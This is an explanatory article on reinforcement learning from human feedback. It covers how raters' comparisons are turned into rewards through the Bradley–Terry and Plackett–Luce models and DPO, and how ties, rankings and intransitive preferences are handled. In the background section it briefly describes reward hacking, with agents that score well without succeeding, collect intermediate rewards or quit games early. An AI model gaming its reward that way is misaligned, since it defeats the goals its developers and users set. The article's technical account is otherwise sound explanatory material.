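# Human Feedback in RLHF: The Judgements People Give and How They Become Training Signal

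## How a human judgement becomes a reward: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of what the models do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system improves by trial and error. It receives a numerical score, called a reward, for its actions and learns to favour those that earn high rewards. Usually a designer writes the rule that produces the reward, as with the points in a video game. In RLHF, a program infers the rule from human judgements. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the method by the fact that people set the objective and keep refining it during training, whereas a designer would have to fix it in advance.

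Most people have encountered the results of RLHF in chatbots. A language model that has only had its first training, on large amounts of text, continues whatever text it receives. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes such a model as a "document generator", which later training turns into a conversational assistant. Most providers rely heavily on RLHF for that later training but disclose little about how they do it.

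The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action the system might take next. For a language model, the actions are the possible answers to a given prompt. People called raters judge the answers, and their choices, stored with the prompts and answers, make up the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from these data to give any answer a single number, including answers no rater has seen.

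### One judgement through the loop

In an invented example, the prompt is "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the policy produces two answers. Answer A has several paragraphs on food hygiene before the yes. Answer B is an immediate yes, with advice to cool the rice quickly first. A rater reads both and picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the choice become one record in the preference data.

Suppose that before this comparison the reward model gave A a reward of 1.2 and B a reward of 0.9. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater chooses one answer over the other, gives B about a 43% chance of winning. The rater chose B, so training adjusts the reward model to make that choice more probable, which raises B's reward relative to A's. A single comparison changes the rewards very little, but it also affects other answers,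 because the same parameters produce every reward. Answers that resemble B will tend to gain reward too. Since the rater didn't say which of B's features mattered, the resemblance might be in brevity, directness or just an early "yes".

Next the policy generates new answers to many prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers, but some of them can go to raters as new pairs to start the process again.

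Working systems add steps around this core. Developers normally begin by training the model to imitate a curated set of good answers, according to the summary of standard stages in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). When several raters have judged the same answers, someone must also decide how to combine their verdicts, for instance by majority. Coyne (2026) lists this as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference data. It still starts from the same human choices, so most questions about what those choices mean still apply.

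### Why ask people to judge

Writing a reward function by hand, the obvious alternative to learning one from human judgements, is difficult for some tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write "the egg is nicely scrambled" in those terms. A designer can write a simpler reward that usually goes along with success, but a system that optimises it hard enough tends to find ways to score well without succeeding, which is called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues' examples include agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid negative scores.

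Another option is to have a person demonstrate the task, so that the system can copy the demonstration or infer which reward the person was pursuing. This requires someone who can perform the task, and a person cannot easily demonstrate how a simulated robot with many joints and a body nothing like a human's should move. Kaufmann and colleagues note that even with good demonstrations, the system struggles to do better than the demonstrator, many different rewards can explain the same demonstration, and people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

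Judging a behaviour is easier than producing it, so someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one. The case for RLHF rests on this difference, which varies by task. A backflip takes a second to check, but assessing a long legal argument may take nearly as much skill as writing one.

Reward models exist because it would take too much time for people to score everything a reinforcement learning system does. Systems of the kind Christiano and colleagues worked with need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model learns from a small number of human judgements and can then score a very large amount of behaviour.

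### The 2017 experiments

Learning from human judgements was by then an old idea. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to two groups that independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011, and earlier researchers had trained agents on rewards that people gave directly. Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the idea at a larger scale. They set out to train neural networks on simulated robots and Atari video games without giving the learning agent access to the score.

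Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its policy to maximise the predicted reward, the system sent raters pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and raters took 3 to 5 seconds per query on average. They could choose a clip, call the pair a tie or say that they could not tell. To make good use of the raters' time, the researchers trained several reward models and mostly asked about pairs on which these models disagreed, though in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

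With 700 comparisons, the agent performed nearly as well on eight simulated robotics tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent learned substantially on most of them and matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Across the experiments, raters saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

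The more telling demonstrations were of behaviours that had no reward function, so the evidence of success is video. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged one learned to run on a single leg from 800. In the driving game Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught the agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The result is convincing for a backflip, but the researchers did the judging themselves and knew exactly what they wanted.

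The hired raters in the main experiments were supposed to apply someone else's criteria rather than their own preferences. Their instructions told them to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and defined "better" for each task. For the hopping robot, the first priority was movement to the right, with height as the tiebreaker. On one task, the instructions went beyond the existing goal by asking raters to favour a four-legged robot that stood upright. Their judgements trained the robot better than those of a program that compared clips by the task's true reward.

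The experiments also showed that the timing of feedback matters. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, using a program in place of raters, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from comparisons of an early, clumsy policy's behaviour. As the policy changed, it reached situations those comparisons did not cover, and the predicted rewards there were unreliable. Collecting new comparisons throughout training corrects this, because they cover the policy's current behaviour.

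### Human feedback in 2026

Human judgements are now one source of reward among several. Developers prefer to have a program check the result where it can, as with a sum or a set of software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model trained with several sources of reward. The company first trained it with checkable rewards on work ranging from mathematics to office tasks, then trained more than ten specialist versions and distilled their skills back into it. The specialist for instruction-following and factuality got its rewards from programs and from a language model acting as judge, with some RLHF mixed in to preserve helpfulness. The chat specialist was trained with RLHF, but its rewards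 came directly from another language model that compares pairs of answers. Human judgements enter through the data used to train such a reward model. For the smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one to reproduce recorded preference rankings and helpfulness scores, using data that included people's choices from a public chatbot arena and synthetic safety examples. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

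### Feedback as evidence

Nobody ever observes the reward that all this is meant to recover. There is a record that a rater picked B, and there is a number that the reward model assigns to B, but what the person wanted appears in neither. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, therefore treat each piece of feedback as evidence about an intended reward. The learner starts with a belief about which reward functions are plausible, and each choice updates it by Bayes' rule:

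P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

Here r is a candidate reward function and c is the choice. P(r) is how plausible the candidate was before the choice, and P(c | r) is how likely a person with that reward function would be to make that choice. In the rice example, suppose there are only two candidates, one that favours directness and one that favours thoroughness, and that they start out equally plausible. Suppose also that a person who wants directness would pick B 80% of the time, and a person who wants thoroughness would pick it 30% of the time. After one choice of B, the probability that the person wants directness rises from 50% to about 73%. A second, independent choice of B raises it to about 88%. In systems built on large neural networks, training the reward model usually means searching for the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, rather than tracking a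 whole range of candidates.

A person's choice between options gives evidence only about the ways the options differ. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. A person compares two routes that both reach the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. If people never made mistakes, that choice would rule out every reward function under which walking over the rug is good, but it would give no information about how much the person cares about reaching the goal.

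Coyne argues that developers shift between different views of the raters' role. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, as the contractors with the hopping robot did, and the designers can overrule them at will. In the second, raters supply independent evidence, either about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what their community finds acceptable. In the third, raters represent the public and have some authority to decide how the system should behave, so their choices are closer to votes than to measurements. The Bayesian account fits the first two roles fairly well but fits the third badly, because a vote can bind people without being evidence that the majority is right.

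*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the usual calculation needs, whatever the target: the rater has a preference, the task captures it, and combining the answers of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. The paper treats the first two as matters of degree. Some choices carry a strong signal, some carry a weak one that depends on context, and some carry none.

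If a rater has no preference and clicks at random, choosing B is equally likely under both candidate rewards, so the belief in the rice example should stay at 50%. The calculation still moves it to 73%, because it treats the random click as a preference. Christiano and colleagues allowed roughly for error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, but they applied this rate to every rater and every question. The stored data don't help distinguish random clicks from real preferences either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that these data typically include the prompt, the answers and the choice, but seldom anything about the rater's condition or what the rater had seen before.

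A rater can also have a clear preference that the question doesn't capture. People who knew what good play was may have been unable to see it in the two-second Q*bert clips. The same thing can happen with language models when a rater has a few minutes to compare two answers whose faults would take an hour to find.

Combining many judgements works when each is a noisy sample of one stable preference, because the errors vary and largely cancel as the data grow. More data does not remove errors that raters share. If most raters slightly favour the longer answer because it looks more careful, using ten times as many raters will give a more precise estimate of a preference that still includes this bias. When raters disagree because they want different things, the average may describe a preference that none of them holds.

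## Choosing between answers: pairwise comparison and ranking

Most preference data consist of choices between answers to the same prompt. Raters often supply more detail, but Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that almost every developer reduces each record to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training on it.

### What the rater sees

A typical screen shows the prompt, two answers side by side and a row of options. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, participants picked the answer they would rather receive. Their five options ran from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and they could add a note explaining their choice. They were told to give an overall preference, with no suggestion that more personalised answers were better.

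Rating interfaces differ in what they let raters express. Lambert shows an early Anthropic interface on which raters reviewed a whole conversation before rating. They used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one answer. The public Chatbot Arena offered a tie button. OpenAI has shown ChatGPT users two answers from different test models, and image generators often present several pictures and record which one the user picks.

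*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the longer procedure OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow written instructions. About 40 contractors had to infer what each prompt's author wanted, and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. They scored every answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore correctly prefer different answers to the same prompt at the two stages. A recorded choice depends on the rater's instructions, which, as Lambert notes, people outside the lab normally never see.

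Researchers usually expect comparing answers to be easier than scoring them because scoring requires a consistent scale. A rater who gives the first answer 6 out of 7 has little room left for a much better one, and a second rater may use 6 to mean something else. A comparison needs no scale. In work with short video clips, Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give "in some domains" and as useful as scores for learning what people preferred. The argument that judging an answer is easier than producing one doesn't favour comparisons, because it applies to scores as well. Comparisons also lose information about how good the answers are, since picking the better of two bad answers leaves the same record as picking the better of two good ones.

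### From strengths to the Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952, and statisticians have long used it to rank sports teams from match results. The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives every answer a hidden strength p, which must be positive. The chance that A wins is its share of the total:

P(A over B) = pA / (pA + pB)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins 75% of the time. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so it is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^rA then gives:

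P(A over B) = e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)) = σ(rA − rB)

Here σ is the logistic, or sigmoid, function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives each player's chance of winning.

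| Reward gap | Chance that the higher-reward answer wins | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 7 to 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Each extra unit of reward multiplies an answer's odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7. Raters' choices also imply a reward gap between two answers. If 70 of 100 raters choose A and 30 choose B, the implied gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

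The 70% can mean the share of raters who pick A or how often a single rater would pick A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from a population of raters whose preferences are fixed. Each answer has a true value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of raters who pick A is exactly σ(rA − rB). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model of 1927, which has a similar curve. The paper notes that the choice itself can also be treated as random, so that the same rater would pick A on some days and B on others. Both kinds of variation occur. When ten participants in the memory study repeated their judgements after three days, they preferred the same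 answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

### What one label does to the rewards

Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For one comparison, the loss, which is the quantity training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This is the cross-entropy loss used in classification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is near zero when the model assigns a probability near 1 to the answer the person chose, 0.69 when it assigns 0.5, and large when it assigns a probability near 0.

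In the frozen-rice example, the rater chose the short answer B, with a reward of 0.9, over the long answer A, with 1.2. The model had assigned that choice a probability of 43%, so the loss is about 0.85. A gradient descent step on this loss pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down, both in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here 1 − P is 0.57. If training could change the two rewards directly, a step of one tenth of that size would take B to 0.96 and A to 1.14, and the predicted probability of choosing B would rise from 43% to 45%. In practice, training changes the network's parameters, so the actual changes depend on how those parameters affect each answer's reward.

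If the model already gave a rater's choice a 95% chance, the gradient from that label with respect to the reward gap has a size of only 0.05, so training concentrates on the choices the model failed to predict. These gradients also determine where the rewards settle. Suppose 100 raters judge one pair and 70 choose A. If P is the predicted chance of choosing A, each of those 70 labels widens A's lead in proportion to 1 − P, and each of the other 30 narrows it in proportion to P. The two effects balance when 70 × (1 − P) = 30 × P, which gives P = 0.7 and a reward gap of 0.85. If all 100 raters choose A, no label narrows the gap, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The learned gap then stays finite only because of the network's limits or because training ends early.

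### Allowing for slips

Under the plain formula, a rater almost never picks an answer whose reward is far lower. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people misclick or lose concentration at some constant rate, however obvious the better option is. Their assumption that raters respond at random 10% of the time changes the prediction to:

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(rA − rB) + 0.05

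The 0.05 is there because half of the random responses land on A. Predictions now stay between 5% and 95%. The adjustment has little effect on close pairs and a large effect on lopsided ones. In the rice example, the force of the label drops from 0.57 to 0.51. If a rater picks an answer that trails by 5 points of reward, the force drops from 0.99 to about 0.11, so one careless click can no longer change the rewards much. The adjustment also slows learning when the rater is right and the reward model is confidently wrong, because the formula discounts surprising labels equally whether they are correct or mistaken. The loss that OpenAI published for InstructGPT has no such term.

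### When each pair has one judgement

Frequencies like 70 out of 100 are rare in preference data because a developer with money for 100,000 judgements usually collects one for each of 100,000 different pairs. A single label gives an observed frequency of either 100% or 0%, and the same label could result from an underlying chance of 51% or 99%.

Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, which compares whole models. It had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which was enough to estimate each model's score separately. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for every answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and the scores would not help with new answers.

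The reward model avoids this because it doesn't keep a separate score for each answer. It computes every reward from the answer's embedding, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a text, so answers with similar embeddings get similar rewards. Sports analysts similarly estimate an untested team's ability from its players and budget. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each comparing a direct answert with a thorough one on a different prompt, and the direct answer wins 700 times. A single comparison can't show how often people would prefer that direct answer, but a model that detects directness can fit a reward gap of about 0.85 to all the pairs. This gap is an estimate for the whole group, and individual pairs may differ from it. For example, 95% of people may want the direct answer to a question about freezing rice, while most may want the thorough answer to one about reheating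 it safely.

Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated reward gaps approach the true ones with enough comparisons, if the true reward changes smoothly with the embedding. Their result favours comparisons between answers of similar quality, because when one answer is almost certain to be preferred, a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the gap. Raising the probability from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.7.

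Learning from other pairs also spreads mistakes about why people chose one answer over another. A label does not record which quality decided the comparison, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the model infers the reason from patterns that similar samples share. If the winning answers in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where neither affected the choice.

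### Ranking several answers at once

Once a rater has read four answers, ranking them takes much less work than judging new pairs. For this reason, OpenAI showed its InstructGPT raters between 4 and 9 answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 comparisons and 9 yield 36. The training set had about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs.

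The pairs taken from a single ranking depend on one another. If a rater orders four answers A, B, C, D, the three choices between neighbours determine the other three. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but four answers have only 24 possible orders. For nine answers, there are about 69 billion patterns of independent choices and 362,880 orders. A rater also cannot use a ranking to record a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A, so rankings cannot show whether people have such preferences.

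OpenAI ran into the overlap during training. When it shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones, after a single pass. Each answer could appear in K − 1 different pairs, and so contribute to as many as eight separate updates, which had much the same effect as repeating the data. OpenAI's solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together in a single batch element. The network computes each answer's reward once, the program adds up the losses of all the pairs, and the answer contributes to one update. This removed the overfitting and saved computation, since nine answers needed nine passes through the network instead of 36. The loss for one prompt was the average over its pairs:

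loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. OpenAI dropped ties. A batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

The Plackett–Luce model avoids splitting the ranking in the first place. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, present it as a generalisation of Bradley–Terry. It describes a ranking as a series of choices in which the rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three answers:

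P(A, then B, then C) = [e^rA / (e^rA + e^rB + e^rC)] × [e^rB / (e^rB + e^rC)]

Under the Plackett–Luce model, if answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the full order has probability 0.49. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Treating the ranking as three independent Bradley–Terry comparisons gives a similar probability, 0.47, but also assigns about 13% probability to circular results (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A), which no ranking can contain. Plackett–Luce assumes that raters work from the top down. If they started by eliminating the worst answer, the probabilities would generally follow a different formula.

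Rankings can also help show whether raters fall into groups with different tastes. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairs alone cannot identify such groups, so rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

### The same label in direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model without training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is a policy that earns high reward without drifting far from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. A constant β sets how heavily drifting counts against it. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same for the reference policy, the best possible policy for a given reward is:

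π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In other words, it takes the reference probabilities, multiplies up the answers with high reward and rescales so that everything sums to 1. The rescaling factor Z(x) requires a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive to compute. Rearranging the equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

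Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Substituting into the earlier loss, with y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Reward modelling treats the rater's choice as evidence that the chosen answer has a higher reward. DPO treats it as evidence that the policy should raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. The policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so every ratio between their probabilities is 1 and the loss gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, even if the policy is a million times more likely to write one than the other.

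The right size for the shift depends on β. A 70–30 split among raters implies a reward gap of 0.85. With β at 0.5, which the researchers used for summarising posts, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one should grow by a factor of about 5.4. With their default of 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. Small changes can produce a factor that large in a long answer, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its words or word fragments. Raising the probability of each of 175 fragments by 5% is enough.

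Each update pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and updates are largest for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. The loss depends only on how the two probabilities shift relative to each other, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. A rater who picks B over A has not said how often the model should write B.

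### What comparisons leave undetermined

The cancellation of Z(x) is one case of a general limit. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the Bradley–Terry predictions stay the same. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.9 for the rice answers would fit the data as well as 1.2 and 0.9. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this also holds for Plackett–Luce rankings, and that reward functions that differ only in this way lead to the same best policy.

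The constant does not affect the choice among answers to one prompt. But it makes the zero point arbitrary, so a positive reward is not evidence of a good answer. If a poem gets a reward of 3 and some tax advice gets 1, that does not show that the poem is better, because the relative level of the two rewards comes from the network's starting parameters and how it generalises. A developer who discards every answer below a fixed reward, or who averages rewards over different prompts, relies on a comparison that no rater made.

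Developers set the level of the rewards by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that answers written by its contractors scored zero on average. Either step sets one overall level and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. In DPO, the formula itself determines a level for each prompt.

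Comparing answers to different prompts would supply some of the missing information. Sun and colleagues found that it produced better reward models, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. However, they replaced human raters with another reward model, which scored every answer and so could compare a poem with tax advice as easily as two poems. The experiment therefore could not show whether people can make such comparisons meaningfully.

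The size of the unit is also a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry from a more general model in which the difference in quality is itself uncertain. The derivation needs three assumptions, one of which is that this uncertainty has a scale of exactly 1. A reward gap therefore measures a difference in quality relative to the noise in people's choices. If raters chose more carefully, the rewards for the same two answers would be further apart.

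### Whether Bradley–Terry is the right model

Suppose that raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 1. The gap between A and C is therefore about 2, so A should beat C 88% of the time. Weaker assumptions give only a minimum rate, which is 73% under strong stochastic transitivity and 50% under weak stochastic transitivity.

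Circular preferences violate all of these. They can arise when a person judges different comparisons by different qualities. Someone might prefer a one-line answer about rice to a full page because it is quicker to read, and prefer a paragraph to the one-liner because the extra safety advice is worth a few seconds. The same person might then prefer the full page to the paragraph because both take some reading and the page is more complete. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three choices.

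Bradley–Terry can also fail when the preferences don't form a circle. If A beat C 80% of the time in the example above, the order would be consistent, but the prediction of 88% would still be wrong. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) splits the data into a part that a single scale explains and a cyclic remainder. Any remainder means that the model does not fit, but circles appear only when the remainder outweighs the part that the scale explains.

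Ordinary preference data are poorly suited to checking whether preferences are transitive. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, observes that earlier tests usually assumed transitivity and looked for violations, so finding none might only mean there was too little data. Toyoda's test accepts transitivity only on positive evidence. It needs repeated comparisons of every pair, between 100 and 900 in the simulations, but preference data typically cover only a small fraction of the possible pairs, with one comparison each.

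Language models are easier to question repeatedly than people, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every model and dataset it tested. In one set of moral dilemmas, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. These results matter for reward models trained on AI judgements, but they are weak evidence about human raters, who may be more or less consistent than the models.

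Other researchers have built reward models that can represent circles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives each answer several numbers instead of one. With two numbers per answer, the score of A against B is a1 × b2 − a2 × b1, which replaces the reward gap inside σ. Three answers spaced evenly round a circle can then each beat the next, and if the second number is the same for every answer, the formula becomes Bradley–Terry again. On circular preferences, the new model predicted 100% of choices correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for Bradley–Terry. But the researchers constructed those circles by taking answers with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness and switching the quality that decided each comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same construction and adds a fourth answer that beats the other three. The models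 first learned to identify this answer, which brought them to 75% accuracy, and learned the circle afterwards. Neither study shows how often circles occur in people's choices.

Results on ordinary data are mixed. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Zhang and colleagues' method raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. They also trained policies with their model and with a Bradley–Terry model, and had a language model judge the answers. The policies trained with their model won more often in all 12 comparisons, but also wrote longer answers every time. After a correction for length, the Bradley–Terry policies did better in 10 of the 12.

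Some developers treat circles as mistakes. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for inconsistent groups of labels and corrects or down-weights the labels that conflict with a trusted reward model. This is sensible if most circles come from slips, but it would also erase genuine ones, because a reward model that gives each answer a single number will always conflict with at least one label in a circle. The paper acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive and leaves models of such preferences to future work.

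Sun and colleagues question Bradley–Terry for a different reason. They argue that training needs rewards in the right order but doesn't need accurate probabilities. Their alternative labels each chosen answer a win and each rejected answer a loss, without pairing them. It then trains an ordinary classifier to predict wins from an answer's embedding and uses the classifier's output as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs, they tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally did better and held up better as labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated raters judged each answer by a single score and made errors according to the same logistic curve that Bradley–Terry assumes. The results are therefore evidence about which method handles that kind of noise better, but they cannot show whether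 people's choices follow the curve.

*From Approximation to Emergence* calls Bradley–Terry a "local approximation" that is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that description fits this evidence well. Researchers have largely not measured how well the model approximates human judgements of chatbot answers. Doing so would require many repeated human judgements of the same sets of three or more answers, which none of these tests of the model had.

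## Ties and answers that cannot be compared

The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, but raters often say that neither answer is better. On Chatbot Arena, about 19% of votes between May 2023 and August 2024 were ties and another 17% were for "both are bad". How developers should handle these judgements depends on what the rater meant.

### What a tie can mean

Suppose a rater sees two new answers to the question about freezing cooked rice. The answers may give the same advice in nearly the same words, so neither is better. One may be slightly better in a way the rater doesn't notice. The rater may be happy with either and see no point in choosing. Both answers may wrongly state that rice can't be frozen. Or they may give different times for how long frozen rice keeps, and the rater may not know which is right. A single "tie" button could record any of these judgements, but they have different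 implications for the rewards.

| What the rater means | Gap between the two rewards | Level of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Zero | Unknown |
| I can't see a difference | Small | Unknown |
| Both are good enough | Unknown | Both above the rater's standard |
| Both are bad | Unknown | Both below it |
| I can't judge | Unknown | Unknown |

A rater can also fully understand both answers and still be torn, for instance between a quick answer and a thorough one. Improving one answer slightly can help show whether the rater is torn or finds the two equal. If the two were equal, any improvement the rater can notice should make them prefer the improved answer. A rater torn between speed and thoroughness will probably still be torn after the thorough answer gains one more useful tip.

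Many interfaces merge several of these meanings. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) had a category for "negligibly better or unsure", which covers both raters who judged the difference to be tiny and raters who reached no judgement. Its share rose sharply over 14 weekly batches of data. Meta attributes the rise to improvements in the models, which left raters choosing between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but the share would also have risen if raters had become less sure how to judge the better answers.

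A rater who votes "both are bad" judges the answers against a standard outside the pair, rather than only against each other. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a rater who rejects both answers when even the better one falls below a personal threshold. They studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. In the 14 pairs that people compared often in both years, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. Yet among the 2024 votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

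The rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, type and difficulty, so harder prompts do not seem to fully explain it. It also appeared among votes from the same network address, which they used to follow individual people. The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more from AI. Merging the two buttons therefore combines a stable comparison with a judgement whose standard changes over time.

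Merging them also loses information about how good the answers are, which ordinary choices can't provide. Some platforms collect this information but ignore it when they compute scores. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two AI-written games and vote for the better one. A tie and a "both bad" vote each count as half a win for each game, so two broken games affect the scores in the same way as two excellent ones.

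### "Equally good" and "unable to compare"

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues with robots and Atari games, the system stored a label that gave each clip half the credit if a rater marked the two as equally good. If the rater could not compare them, the system left the pair out of the data.

With P for the predicted chance that A wins, the loss for a half-and-half label is:

loss = −½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

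The loss for a tie is lowest when P is 50%, which means the two rewards are equal. If A leads by 1 point of reward, P is 73%, and the tie narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.23. A win for A would have widened the gap, with a magnitude of 0.27. If A leads by 5 points, the magnitude for a tie is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. A tie therefore has the most effect when the reward model gave one answer a high probability of winning.

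The half-and-half label has the same effect as one vote for A and one for B, each at half weight. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a pair that everyone finds equal from one where half the people prefer A and half prefer B, because it learns a gap of zero in both cases.

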